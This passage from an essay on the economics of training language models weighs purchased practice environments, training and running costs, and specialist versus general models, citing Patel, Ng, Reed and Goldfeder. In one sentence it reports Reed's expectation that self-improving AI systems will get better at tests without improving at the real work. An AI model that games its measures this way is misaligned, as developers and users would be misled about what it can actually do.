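Patel thinks language models depend on the same kind of laborious collection. He points to job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic company filings and consultants to produce exemplary market research. Their examples make the model more likely to produce a good answer in that field, and it can then practise against a grader. Patel considers this practice a way of making data too, because the developer uses computing power to find good answers and then trains the model to produce them.

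Andrew Ng similarly argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that, to teach a model to use a web browser, developers may have to build many simulated websites for it to practise on. Ng also thinks that models generalise to some extent, and that this, together with piecemeal additions, will keep progress rapid. Patel puts more weight on how little a model gains beyond what its developers have paid for.

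Even so, this collection is cheap compared with computing. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments. They put OpenAI's projected research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion. Vendors charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, so a laboratory can save money by buying problems that its rivals can also buy. Laboratories can also reuse their purchases. OpenAI bought hundreds of practice websites for its ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis, and can reuse them for later models.

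Patel accepts that an enormous training bill can be worth paying when one trained model serves everyone. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 problems, each costing $2,000 plus $2,400 of computing. The total is $44 million, or 4.4 cents per session over a billion sessions. For a rare speciality with only 10,000 sessions, the same training would cost $4,400 per session, and hiring a person may be cheaper.

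Running the model also costs money, but usually much less than human labour. Redwood Research estimates that current models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks long enough that the models succeed only half the time. If a person redoes the failed half, the total rises to 53% of the human cost, plus the cost of identifying the failures. The saving therefore depends much more on reliability than on the price of computing.

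### Practice that does not exist yet

Patel's calculation assumes that a developer can buy the practice. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this practice does not exist for most important tasks, and that a more sample-efficient algorithm would not help because it would have no samples to use. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed expects AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre to get better at tests without improving equally at the work the tests are meant to measure.

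Reed thinks programming is an exception because the internet contains the work itself as well as writing about it. For running a company or negotiating a ceasefire, the internet contains mainly descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess. His example is Dominion, a card game that Claude can write about persuasively but does not play very well.

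In his view, simulation does not solve this, because nobody can grade success at a task they do not yet understand. He adds the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so some of the information a business needs does not exist until the business offers something for sale.

A learner that adapted very quickly could start with no relevant experience and learn what it needed in its first days on the job. Reed replies that its developers would need a wide range of real problems to tell whether they had built such a learner. That is a good reason to expect some practice on real problems, but it doesn't show that each new job would need a lot of it. On ARC-AGI-3, models learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, which suggests that fast learning can carry over to new tasks, at least when the rules are fixed and the goal is definite.

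Reed's argument is strongest where results come slowly and nobody can repeat the attempt. A company can launch a product in a given market only once under the same conditions, so it cannot buy the other 63 attempts at any price.

### Specialists and general models

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks instead of how many it can already do. They want a system that can learn to surpass people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They reject the idea that human intelligence is general, and point out that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with a computer.

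They expect this fast learning to produce specialists. A system that spreads limited resources over many tasks has less for each, and training on one task can interfere with another. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which succeeded with a design and training data chosen for that problem. They doubt that one system would be the best at both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry.

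They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. This is weak support, because most possible problems have no pattern, while real tasks have a great deal in common. Their measure is also incomplete without a unit. A system that learns a game in an hour on 10,000 GPUs takes little time but a lot of computation, and it may need few or many samples.

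General models have overtaken specialised ones in some fields. In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, one of them AlphaGeometry2, together scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. A year later, general language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. In September 2025, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. General models have since begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

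They reached this level by practising on large numbers of checkable problems, after learning from text that covers almost every subject. The shared training changes the economics of building one narrow system after another. Suppose that a narrow system costs s for each task, while a general model costs F once and then m for each task. The general model is cheaper when the number of tasks is greater than

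F / (s − m)

With invented figures of $1 billion for F, $11 million for s and $1 million for m, the shared model becomes cheaper than separate narrow systems after 100 tasks. If it needs almost as much data for each new task as a narrow system, m is close to s and the shared training may never pay for itself. Patel's account of skill-by-skill data implies that m is high, but the results on ARC-AGI-3 imply that it is low for small games.

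General models still fall short on problems without checkable answers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, even though the first two lead its general index of AI capability.

Narrow systems also keep an advantage where a network has to be small and fast. A racing drone must correct its course many times a second using a computer light enough to carry, so a large language model could not fly it. But a general model can help build a small network or program for such a task. Codex, for example, has written programs for simulated tasks. The cost of formulating each task, which used to require a team of specialists, is now falling too.
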